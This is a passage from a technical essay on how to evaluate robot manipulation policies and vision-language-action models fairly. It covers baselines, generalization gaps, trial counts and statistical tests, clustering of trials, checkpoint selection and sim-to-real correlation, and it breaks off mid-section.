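If a small policy trained only on demonstrations of the task does as well as a VLA, the VLA's broad pretraining gave no visible benefit on that test. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) made this comparison on a two-armed robot in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*. They trained ACT, a specialist that takes no instructions, from scratch on each task, and fine-tuned the VLA π0 on the same single-task demonstrations. ACT was the most stable policy in-distribution, while π0 adapted better to new positions and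 new objects. This suggests that pretraining helped π0, but the two networks also differ in size and design. Training π0's own network from scratch on the same demonstrations would isolate the effect of pretraining.

Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 with specialist models trained by reinforcement learning to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. The single general model performed about as well as the specialists, and completed more boxes and laundry items per hour. However, its training data included recordings of those specialists, and a version trained without any recordings of autonomous robots did worse on all the tasks. The comparison therefore shows that one model can learn the skills of several specialists, but not that it could have learned them without the specialists.

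Web pretraining is hard to remove completely. When Physical Intelligence left web data out of π0.5's training mixture, the model still started from a vision-language model pretrained on web data. In image research, Mayilvahanan and colleagues came closer to a full removal. They started with 200 million web images, including at least 16 million drawings, paintings and similar images, and retrained CLIP on natural photographs alone. This removed a significant part of CLIP's apparent robustness.

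### Removing the most diverse fifth

An ablation that removes data also shrinks the training set, which can lower performance whatever the data contained. Physical Intelligence controlled for this by training three versions of π0.7: one on all the data, one without the 20% that had the most varied tasks, and one without a random 20%. It tested them on short tasks for which it had collected no robot data, drawn from a set that includes scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones. The version without the diverse data did significantly worse than the other two.

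Both reduced versions trained on the same amount of data, so quantity can't explain the difference. The experiment is good evidence that the contents of the diverse portion matter for unfamiliar tasks, but weaker evidence that π0.7 recombines skills. A random cut leaves about four fifths of the episodes that resemble any given test task, but a cut that targets unusual tasks might remove most of those episodes. The model may have needed variety, or it may have needed a few close matches that happened to be in the diverse portion. Counting the behavioral matches in each removed portion, with a method like RADAR, would help distinguish these explanations.

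A similar experiment with images suggests that variety in the training data itself helps generalization. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), CLIP models trained on many styles of image generalized better to a style missing from training than models trained mostly on natural images.

Physical Intelligence also trained eight versions of π0.7 on four sets of laundry demonstrations, ranging from the best 30% to all of them, with and without labels for speed and quality. With the labels, performance kept improving as the set grew and its average quality fell, but without them, adding the poorer demonstrations could make the model worse. This result concerns learning from mixed data rather than generalization, because laundry was a familiar task.

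### Ten experienced operators

π0.7's other strong comparison is with the ten operators who, like the model, were new to folding shirts with the UR5e arms. Physical Intelligence recruited them from the most experienced 2% of its staff, with an average of about 375 hours at the controls of various robots. Each made three attempts, with no practice before the first. The starting position, time limit and scoring were the same as for the model.

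| | Shirts folded successfully | Average progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| π0.7 with generated subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |

The operators' results show that the arms can fold shirts, and they provide a baseline for the model's 80% success rate. That rate would have been very surprising if the operators had succeeded only 20% of the time, and would have shown clear room for improvement if they had succeeded every time.

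The comparison doesn't show that π0.7 folds shirts as well as an expert. Physical Intelligence describes the UR5e as hard to control remotely, so the operators' score partly reflects the difficulty of the controls. The operators would probably also improve with a day's practice, while the model wouldn't improve without further training, although two thirds of the operators' attempts already followed at least one earlier try. The comparison also doesn't show how much switching to the new robot lowered either side's score, because that would require both sides' scores on the familiar robot under the same rules.

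The operators' reported success rate of 80.6% is slightly inconsistent with ten people making three attempts each. In 30 trials, 24 successes would give 80.0% and 25 would give 83.3%. The company may have averaged the results differently or counted a different number of trials. Either way, the 0.6-point discrepancy is smaller than the 3.3 points that one more successful shirt would add.

### DomainBed

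Earlier work in image recognition shows the risk of weak baselines. By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of training methods for domain generalization, in which a model learns from several kinds of image, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then classifies another kind, such as sketches. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a common test called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks on seven datasets. They compared eight of these methods with ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools all the training images and minimizes the average error.

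With careful tuning, ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the best specialized method averaged 67.2%. ERM also beat the earlier published results in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison. They suspected that a larger network, more varied image editing during training and better tuning had made the difference. Earlier researchers had been comparing new methods with ordinary training that nobody had tried hard to improve.

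How researchers chose settings mattered more than which method they used. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used some images from the test domain to choose each method's settings, ERM's average rose to 68.9%. On one dataset of colored digits, a method called IRM went from 51.8%, slightly below ERM, to 70.2%, well above it. A paper that tuned only IRM this way could have reported a large improvement over ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argued that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings without the test data.

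Later work has produced some gains over ERM, but they don't carry over reliably between tasks. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of inputs such as video and sound. The best specialized method scored 66.6% at judging sentiment, against 65.6% for ERM, and 78.2% at diagnosing motor faults, against 69.9%. A method called MBCD had the highest average at recognizing kitchen actions from video and sound, five points above ERM, but came last on motors. Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal overall, which understates the kitchen and motor results, but their finding that no method wins consistently is better supported.

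*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) notes that data leakage often compromises tests of out-of-distribution generalization for web-trained models like CLIP. Web pretraining creates the same problem for vision-language-action models (VLAs).

### Unequal comparisons

DomainBed's main lesson for robotics is that a baseline needs as much care as the new system. Robot researchers can easily break this rule by accident, because each model comes with its own training recipe. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT and another VLA, RDT-1B, on their whole dataset for about three weeks each, but trained π0 and ACT only on the demonstrations for one task at a time, which took about two days for π0 and a few hours for ACT. Training every model for the same number of hours wouldn't be fair either, since a small network needs less training. But because of these differences, π0 can be compared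 more cleanly with ACT than with OpenVLA-OFT. A more serious fault is to fine-tune the new model on a thousand demonstrations and the baseline on a hundred, and then credit the new model's design for the better result.

Prompts can create the same imbalance. π0.7's developers spent half an hour rewording the air-fryer instructions. If they had then given the reworded instructions unchanged to an older model, part of the difference in results would have come from tuning the prompt for π0.7. To avoid this, researchers can try the same number of rewordings for every system and choose among them using tasks outside the test.

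Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper saves time but carries over its errors and test conditions. Li and colleagues found that ST-P3, a driving planner often used as a baseline, was trained and evaluated with partly incorrect reference paths. Even a simple method's score can vary between papers. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM scores 83.8% on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the best listed method scores 86.4%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported 85.7% for ERM on the same dataset. The setups may differ, but with their figure the gain over ERM would be 0.7 points instead of 2.6.

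A baseline that uses a closed commercial model can become impossible to reproduce, however careful later researchers are, because the company can withdraw the model or update it under the same name. Two papers may then report different scores for what looks like the same baseline, and nobody can tell whether the test or the model changed. Researchers should report the exact version and the date of the runs, and should test the new system and the closed one in the same period. LLaRP's comparison with ChatGPT, for instance, can be repeated only while OpenAI offers the version that Szot and colleagues used.

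### The generalization gap

Even a fair baseline can mislead if the paper reports only out-of-distribution results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory tests an old policy and two new ones on the same chores in a familiar and an unfamiliar kitchen.

| Policy | Familiar kitchen | Unfamiliar kitchen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| New A | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
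| New B | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Suppose two new policies, A and B, each beat an old policy by 20 points in an unfamiliar kitchen. A also beats it by 20 points in the familiar kitchen, perhaps because A has a steadier grip, which helps everywhere. A's OOD gain is therefore little evidence that it handles unfamiliar conditions better. B beats the old policy only in the unfamiliar kitchen, so something about its response to new conditions must have changed. DomainBed's strong scores for empirical risk minimization (ERM) suggest that A's pattern is common, since standard techniques for improving in-distribution accuracy also raised accuracy on new domains.

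The last column is the generalization gap. With $S(p)$ as the success rate under training conditions and $S(q)$ as the rate under the test conditions,

$$G = S(p) - S(q)$$

A small gap isn't good in itself. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time in both kitchens has a gap of zero, and a developer can shrink the gap by making the robot worse in the training kitchen. The gap helps explain a result, but $S(q)$ matters more to a household, which would prefer A to the old policy whatever caused the improvement.

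The in-distribution and OOD tests also have to be equally hard apart from the shift. π0.5, for example, scored 11 points higher on the OOD test, probably because the chores in it were easier.

Finally, which policy generalizes better can depend on the scale used to compare them, and no single scale is correct. The old policy keeps two thirds of its success rate in the unfamiliar kitchen and A keeps three quarters, so A generalizes better by that measure. But the move to the new kitchen divides the odds of success by 2.25 for the old policy and by about 2.67 for A, so A generalizes worse when measured by odds.

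Researchers can avoid the choice by comparing policies that do equally well under familiar conditions. Ma and colleagues came close to this when they added human video to pretraining. Success on clean RoboTwin scenes barely changed, but success on randomized scenes rose more than fivefold, which a generally steadier grip can't explain.

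## How many trials, objects and homes a claim needs

Even with a fair baseline, the difference between two policies can be due to luck. If one succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and the other in 12 of 20, they may be equally good.

Robot papers seldom give readers the information to judge whether a claim rests on enough trials. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that test VLAs and similar policies on real robots, including those on RT-2, OpenVLA and π0.5. These papers usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals or a paired statistical test. Some papers don't report the number of trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for multi-fingered robot hands and found the trial count behind a success rate for only 70 of them, though the survey may have missed a few.

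### What 20 trials can show

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with the observed count. For a success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, the Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96$$

The interval for 12 successes in 20 trials runs from 39% to 78%, and the interval for 14 in 20 runs from 48% to 85%. If two policies both had a true success rate of 65% and each was tested on 20 trials, their results would differ by at least two successes in about six out of ten comparisons.

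To plan a comparison, researchers choose a significance level and a power. At a 5% significance level, the test declares a difference between two equally good policies 5% of the time. Power is the chance that it detects a real difference. For true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with mean $\bar p$, each policy needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

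trials for 80% power. With rates of 60% and 70%, the numerator is about 3.56 and the denominator 0.01, which gives 356 trials per policy. Gao and colleagues give the same figure in their *Physical AI* survey. With 20 trials per policy, the chance of detecting that difference is only about 10%.

| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
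| 50% and 90% | 20 |

The usual 10 to 20 trials can therefore reliably detect only very large differences.

### Matched trials and completion times

Researchers can learn more from each trial by giving both policies the same starting scene. McNemar's test sets aside the scenes where both succeed or both fail, and checks whether the remaining scenes favor one policy more than chance would explain. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a new VLA with π0.5 on 10,030 LIBERO-Plus scenarios. The new model succeeded where π0.5 failed 661 times, and the reverse happened 484 times. The gain is only 1.8 percentage points, but equally good models would produce a difference at least that large about twice in ten million comparisons. If the two models had been tested on different scenes, the standard error of the gain would have been about 0.50 points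 instead of 0.34.

Nobody runs 10,000 matched trials on a real arm. To detect a 5-point difference, McNemar's test needs about 310 pairs of rollouts if the policies disagree on 10% of scenes, and 780 if they disagree on 25%. (Arkhangelskiy's figure of 600 to 1,500 paired rollouts fits the formula only if it counts both policies' rollouts.)

Arkhangelskiy's PhAIL benchmark gets more information from each trial by timing the robot. A success rate with a 30-second limit counts a five-second placement the same as a 29-second one, and a 31-second placement the same as a dropped item. In PhAIL, a Franka arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Arkhangelskiy fine-tuned four models on the same 449 demonstrations, then ran roughly 35 episodes for each combination of model and object, with an operator who didn't know which model was running. People also controlled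 the same arm to provide a reference.

| | Average time per item, capped at 240 s | Speed relative to people, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People steering the arm | 10.5 s | 100% |
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | 13.8% (12.2–15.7%) |
| GR00T N1.6, from Nvidia | 77.2 s | 13.3% (12.0–15.2%) |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% (9.2–13.2%) |
| SmolVLA, a small VLA from Hugging Face | 165.8 s | 6.4% (5.7–7.5%) |

SmolVLA is clearly the slowest, and there isn't enough data to distinguish π0.5 from GR00T. Which model comes first depends on the measure. GR00T placed the most items within 30 seconds (51%, against 47% for π0.5 and 44% for ACT), π0.5 had the highest relative speed, and ACT was the most likely to beat a person on a randomly chosen item.

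To test whether two models differ at all, Arkhangelskiy compares their full timing curves. Let $F_o(t)$ be the share of items of type $o$ that a model places within $t$ seconds, with items lost outside the workspace counted as never placed. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the curves of models A and B, averaged over the four types:

$$\bar D = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{o=1}^{4} \max_t \left|F_o^A(t) - F_o^B(t)\right|$$

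In random subsamples of the data, the timing test distinguished GR00T from ACT at least 80% of the time with 25 episodes per model and object, and π0.5 from ACT with 30. Tests based on success within 30 or 60 seconds didn't reach 80% for either pair. The timing test shows only that two models differ, so finding out which is better requires a separate measure.

The figures of 25 and 30 are probably optimistic. The full data showed no significant difference between π0.5 and GR00T (p = 0.12), yet 63% of subsamples with 30 episodes did. Even identical models almost always show some gap between their measured curves, and subsampling treats that accidental gap as real. The paper also overstates the saving when it estimates that the timing test needs about 30 times fewer rollouts, because it compares gaps of 12 to 18 points between timing curves with a 5-point difference in success rate. Recording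 times still looks worthwhile, since the success-rate tests did much worse on the same close pairs.

### The LIBERO audit

Simulated trials are easy to run, but the best scores on LIBERO are now so close together that even hundreds of rollouts may not separate them. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited new best scores by comparing them with the previous best that each paper quoted. They found that 19.8% of the gains on LIBERO were provably significant at the 5% level, compared with 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 have fewer published results, so their scores are further apart and gains are easier to prove. The *Physical AI* survey cites the audit as finding that many LIBERO improvements lack statistical significance, which is a broader claim than the audit makes.

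Most papers publish only an average success rate, which isn't enough to determine the result of a matched test, which compares two models scene by scene. Suppose model A succeeds in 485 of 500 scenes and model B in 490 of the same 500. If B fails only in scenes where A also fails, a one-sided test gives p = 0.03, which is significant at the 0.05 level. If they never fail in the same scene, B succeeds in 15 scenes where A fails and fails in 10 where A succeeds, and p = 0.21.

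Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated two thresholds for each comparison. A gain below the lower threshold can't be significant under any pattern of individual outcomes, and a gain above the upper one is significant under every pattern. In the example, B would need about 493 successes to pass the upper threshold. The audit shows that readers can't confirm four fifths of LIBERO records from the published scores, though many of those gains may be real. Authors could fix this by publishing the outcome of every rollout.

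When authors test their results for significance, they sometimes find that an apparent gain is not significant. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a version of GR00T-N1.5 with added 3D information averaged 91.5% on LIBERO, and the original averaged 87.9%. The paper attributes the difference to random fluctuation (p = 0.295).

### Why new objects and homes count for more than repeats

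The intervals and trial counts above assume independent trials. Ten attempts to grip one mug aren't ten independent tests of gripping mugs, because a robot that can't hold that mug's handle will fail every time.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation $\rho$ between trials on the same object. If $\rho = 0$, the robot finds every object equally easy. If $\rho = 1$, it always succeeds with some objects and always fails with the rest. With $k$ objects and $m$ trials on each, the $km$ trials carry as much information about objects in general as

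$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. The denominator is called the design effect. With 10 objects, 10 trials on each and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the 100 trials are worth about 18. The table shows other ways to spend 100 trials, with rough 95% margins for a robot that succeeds 60% of the time.

| Objects | Trials on each | Equivalent independent trials | Margin |
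|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 | ±31 points |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | ±23 points |
| 20 | 5 | 33 | ±17 points |
| 50 | 2 | 67 | ±12 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±10 points |

More repeats can't make up for too few objects. As $m$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $k/\rho$, so at this correlation ten objects never provide more information than 20 independent trials. By the same formula, a thousand rollouts in one home would provide only as much information about homes in general as two independent trials, and researchers couldn't use them to estimate how much homes differ. This limit doesn't apply to a claim about only those ten objects or that one home, which researchers can support by running more repeats.

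The value of 0.5 is only an example, but strong correlations do occur. Arkhangelskiy measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between the times for different items in the same episode. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so the whole difference came from the other two, where one policy succeeded in three of ten runs and the other in five.

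Authors can account for clustering when they calculate an interval. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) ran each policy three times on 2,000 LIBERO scenes and treated the scene as the unit, instead of counting 6,000 independent starts. The interval for the 0.47-point difference from a baseline was 0.12 to 0.82 points. Treating whole tasks as the unit widened it to 0.07 to 0.98 points.

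Claims about a training method need several training runs, and claims about VLAs in general need a sample of models. A method can do well because one training run happened to go well, and more rollouts of the same trained policy can't reveal this. *LeapBot-JAC* (2026) reports 200 real trials per model and task, far more than is usual, but it trained each model only once and describes its differences as "descriptive, not significance estimates". In the study of the new VLA on LIBERO-Plus, three further training runs all showed a gain on the Goal suite, but only one of those gains was significant. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that changes the robot's hardware setup, compares task suites using one number from each of eight models. It picked those models by hand, so it limits its conclusion to those eight.

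### Running a fair trial

Good statistical analysis can't correct for a trial that favored one policy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing down what counts as success before the trials, and having someone other than the person who wrote the criterion do the scoring. When three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip over the cup while setting it down, two called the run a failure and one called it a success.

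They also recommend blind testing from matching starting scenes, with the policies alternating within one session. Small changes in a laboratory can affect results more than the difference between the policies does. After their lab was reorganized, one of the shirt-folding policies went from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in eight, from the same starting arrangements. In PhAIL, GR00T's completion rate was 57.8% with the camera and the destination bin on the same side of the workspace, and 35.6% with them on opposite sides. A team that tested two policies on different days could mistake the effect of such a change for an improvement in the policy.

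*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team, 2025) is a much larger study that applied these precautions. A large behavior model (LBM) is a policy that learns many tasks from demonstrations, and Toyota's takes images and an instruction, as a VLA does. The team pretrained its models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including its own demonstrations of more than 500 tasks, then fine-tuned them on individual tasks. The baseline was a policy with the same design, trained from scratch on each task.

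The team ran 50 rollouts on real robots, or 200 in simulation, for nearly every combination of task, policy and condition. For each starting scene on a real robot, a tester ran all the policies in random order without knowing which was which, and restored the scene using an image overlay. Other staff rescored about 27% of the real rollouts and found discrepancies in 2.31% of the success judgments. The table shows on how many tasks the fine-tuned LBM was significantly better than the single-task policy.

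| Tasks | Normal conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data, simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| In the pretraining data, real robot | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| New and simple, simulated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New and complex, simulated | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| New and complex, real robot | 2 of 5 | Not tested |

With the tasks pooled, the fine-tuned LBM was significantly better than the single-task policies in every setting. Without fine-tuning, it was mostly no better than they were, and sometimes worse. The new tasks were absent from pretraining, but the team fine-tuned the LBM on demonstrations of each one before testing it. The result is therefore that the LBM can learn new tasks from much less data. In simulation, it needed less than 30% of the task data to match a policy trained from scratch. On the real task of setting a breakfast table, it did better with 15%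 of the data than the single-task policy did with all of it.

The rise in significant results from 3 to 10 of 16 tasks suggests that pretraining makes policies more robust, as the team concludes. But the number could also have risen because both policies did so well under normal conditions that there was little room for a difference. The pooled results are better evidence, since the gap between the two policies also widened under shift in simulation.

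The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. In its own study, even 200 rollouts per policy revealed a significant advantage for the LBM on only three of the 16 familiar simulated tasks. By the formula above, 200 trials per policy can reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from 64%, and 50 trials can distinguish 50% from 77%. The team's intervals also don't account for randomness in training. After the evaluations, the team found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which may have lowered the performance of the LBM that wasn't fine-tuned.

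Fixed trial counts waste effort when one policy is clearly better. But researchers who check results as they go and stop at the first significant one will find too many false differences. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. A sequential test uses a stricter threshold at each check to keep the overall chance at 5%. Snyder and colleagues published STEP, a sequential test for robot policies, in 2025. According to Gao and colleagues, it compares policies using 10 to 50 trials and can reduce the number of trials by up to 32% at equal power. Toyota's team also used a sequential test for its success rates. These tests save the most trials when the difference between policies is large, and 50 trials are usually too few to detect a 10-point difference.

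### Partial credit

A score for partial progress can show abilities that a success rate misses. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two robot arms pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. One policy served the pancake in only 4 of 23 attempts (17%), but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. If picking up each spatula, flipping the pancake, lifting it and serving it all earn equal credit, the same policy scores 68%. A developer can see from the results for each step that the lifting needs work, but the 17% matters more to a user who wants the pancake served.

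Partial credit can also make differences easier to detect. On Toyota's five complex real-robot tasks, the fine-tuned LBM was significantly better on two when measured by success rate and on four when measured by the share of steps completed. But 50 rollouts of five steps each still count as 50 trials, not 250, because one step can depend on another, as when a robot has to pick up the spatula before it can flip the pancake.

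### Picking the best result

Developers who pick the checkpoint, or saved version, of a policy with the highest test score partly select for luck. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60% and developers test each one 20 times, the best score will average about 76%. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of scenes and testing it on new ones.

Jiang and colleagues built a small network that can't read instructions and receives only a number for each task. It scored between 92.4% and 100% on LIBERO's four suites. They disclose that these are the best test scores among several checkpoints. Choosing the best checkpoint probably inflated the scores by no more than a point or two, so their conclusion that a policy can do well on LIBERO without understanding language still holds.

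A whole field can also tune its policies to one benchmark by reusing it for years. When Jiang and colleagues drew new LIBERO scenes from the same generator, three policies' scores changed by at most 0.62 points, so those policies hadn't been fitted to the exact test scenes. But CALVIN, another simulated benchmark that scores how many tasks in a chain of five a robot completes, always starts the blocks in the same positions in its official test. When the researchers varied those positions within the training range, the average for a VLA called X-VLA fell from 4.17 tasks to 3.14.

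Selective reporting has the same effect as choosing a lucky checkpoint. If two equally good policies attempt ten tasks, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is about 40%, and a paper that reports only a task with such a difference will look convincing. A laboratory can also choose among measures (in PhAIL's data, three policies can each come first, depending on the measure) or discard a bad morning's rollouts because a cable was loose. None of this requires dishonesty. The best protection is to fix the tasks, the main measure, the number of trials and the grounds for discarding a rollout in advance, then publish every result.

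### When a few trials are enough

Real-robot trials are slow, and requiring 356 per policy in every study would stop a lot of useful research. Researchers can reasonably argue that large effects need far fewer. If one policy succeeds in all four of its trials and another fails in all four, the difference is significant (p = 0.03). The fall from 13 successes in 20 to none in eight after the lab reorganization is also convincing, since a policy with a steady 65% success rate would fail every trial in only about one of 4,400 sets of eight. Large effects can also remain significant when trials are strongly clustered. At $\rho = 0.5$, the 420 rollouts of each version of Helix 2.5 in 30 homes would be worth only 56 independent trials, but the difference between 56% and 8% would still be far larger than chance could plausibly explain.

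Even less evidence is needed to show that a robot can do a task at all. One genuine success is enough, and that is often all that early research needs to show. When Physical Intelligence's robot first loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, the interesting question was whether it could do so at all. As with Figure's videos, though, one success doesn't show how often the robot will succeed.

A small laboratory can still make a modest claim about new objects. With time for only 40 rollouts, it could try 40 different objects once each. If the robot succeeded with 24 of them, the 95% interval for its success rate on objects like the 40 sampled would be 45% to 74%.

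## From published results to deployment decisions

A company that wants to put robots in people's homes rarely has test results from those homes. It has a paper, a simulator and perhaps a few hundred rollouts, and it has to infer the rest. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write such reasoning as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

$M(F)$ stands for the benchmark scores of a set of models $F$, $I$ for the conclusion someone wants to draw, and $A$ for the assumptions that connect the scores to the conclusion. The recommended method is to state the conclusion and its assumptions first, then collect evidence for and against each assumption, and narrow the conclusion wherever the evidence is weak. A company deciding whether to deploy a robot usually makes three inferences.

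| Inference | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| The policy does well in simulation, so it will do well on the real robot | The simulator's errors leave the success rate unchanged, or change it by a known amount |
| It does well where researchers tested it, so it will do well where customers use it | The tests cover the conditions of real use, in known proportions |
| It usually completes its tasks, so it is safe | Harmful failures are rare enough, and someone has counted them separately |

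### From simulation to the real robot

Researchers check a simulator by running the same policies in it and on a robot, then comparing the success rates. The usual summary is Pearson's $r$, which equals 1 when the results lie on a rising straight line. It ignores the level, so a simulator that takes 20 points off every policy's success rate can still have a perfect $r$. Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), concerns the order of the policies. With $R_i$ as the real success rate of policy $i$,

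$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

Swapping two policies that are one point apart therefore costs little, while swapping two that are 40 points apart costs a lot.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed MMRV along with SIMPLER, a simulator for policies trained on real data. They put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and tuned the simulated arm until it followed recorded commands closely. Over six policy checkpoints and three groups of tasks, $r$ averaged 0.924. SIMPLER also helped them predict a weakness in a policy called Octo-Base, which never succeeded with one surface on the simulated arm but succeeded 29.3% of the time with another. When the team then wrapped the real arm in gift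 paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive to the change than a comparison policy.

The six checkpoints included one from the start of a training run and one from its end, which even a crude simulator should rank correctly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports a harder test with five newer VLAs, including π0.5 and two versions of GR00T. In that 2026 comparison, SIMPLER's average $r$ was 0.402, against 0.725 for VLA-Arena and 0.785 for a simulator called REALM. Some of the disagreement may come from the small number of real trials. Each policy had five real rollouts per task for each kind of change, or about 45 over nine tasks, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 15 points on a success rate near 50%.

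X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a headline correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, calculated for a single policy across eight tasks. This shows that tasks that are hard in reality also tend to be hard in simulation, but not that the better of two policies would score higher in simulation. The scores also include partial credit. For success rates, the correlation was 0.74, or 0.96 without the three tasks that require precision. In one of those three, the policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts but never in simulation, where the legs could fold when the robot misplaced the glasses, and the policy couldn't recover. Even where the success rates were close, the behavior differed. The real robot picked up a spoon on the first try, while the simulated one typically needed many attempts.

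Other teams replace the physics program with a video model, which takes the policy's next movements and predicts the camera images that would follow. In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) trained one on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table and compared its predictions with real trials of seven π0.5 checkpoints. The overall $r$ was 0.929. On the task in the training data, $r$ was 0.984 and MMRV was 0.022. When the team swapped the destinations of the utensils and the trash, $r$ fell to 0.870 and MMRV rose to 0.171, although the objects and the room were the same.

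Part of the 0.929 correlation reflects differences between the scoring criteria rather than between policies. Tseng and colleagues scored seven checkpoints separately on following the instruction, lifting objects and placing them, then correlated all 21 results together. Every checkpoint was much worse at placing than at following instructions. Assigning every checkpoint the average real rate on each criterion would therefore give an $r$ of about 0.76 without distinguishing between checkpoints.

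The developers of several simulators have used RoboArena, the network of real arms at seven universities, as their reference. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, although $r$ was only 0.68 and a random ordering of four policies would match one time in 24. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports an $r$ of 0.96 for picking up objects, with wider error bars for opening and closing things. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a video model closely reproduced the ranking of eight policies, and the agreement improved with more trials.

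A deployer also needs accurate success rates, which a good ranking of policies doesn't guarantee. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated and real success had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, yet the simulated rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. Underestimates are at least cautious, but video models can overestimate success because they may show a successful lift after a missed grasp. *ProWorld* (2026) calls this an interaction hallucination, and its developers added failed attempts to the training data to reduce it. The baseline models in *DreamTrue* (2026) overrated weak policies the most, and these are the policies a deployer most needs to reject. *DreamTrue*'s new model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator.

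All these checks used policies that the researchers already had. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a new one that reaches different states or exploits a flaw in the simulation. Starting scenes can also be too familiar. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on scenes drawn from the simulator's training distribution.

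Deployers can reduce these problems by running some of the same scenes on the real robot and correcting the simulated average. If $f$ is a simulated score and $y$ a real one, the basic estimate is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i)$$

The first term comes from many simulated trials, and the second is the simulator's average error on $n$ matched scenes. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) combined 60 matched trials with up to 700 additional simulations and reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. They report a correlation of 0.59 between real and simulated scores on matched trials. With the best weighting and unlimited simulation, a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the number of real trials needed by $1 - \rho^2$, so a correlation of 0.59 can save at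 most about 35% of real trials, and the rest must still be run.

### From tested places to operating conditions

Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time in familiar conditions and 65% of the time in unfamiliar ones. If a share $u$ of its work is unfamiliar, its overall success rate is

$$R = 0.95\,(1-u) + 0.65\,u$$

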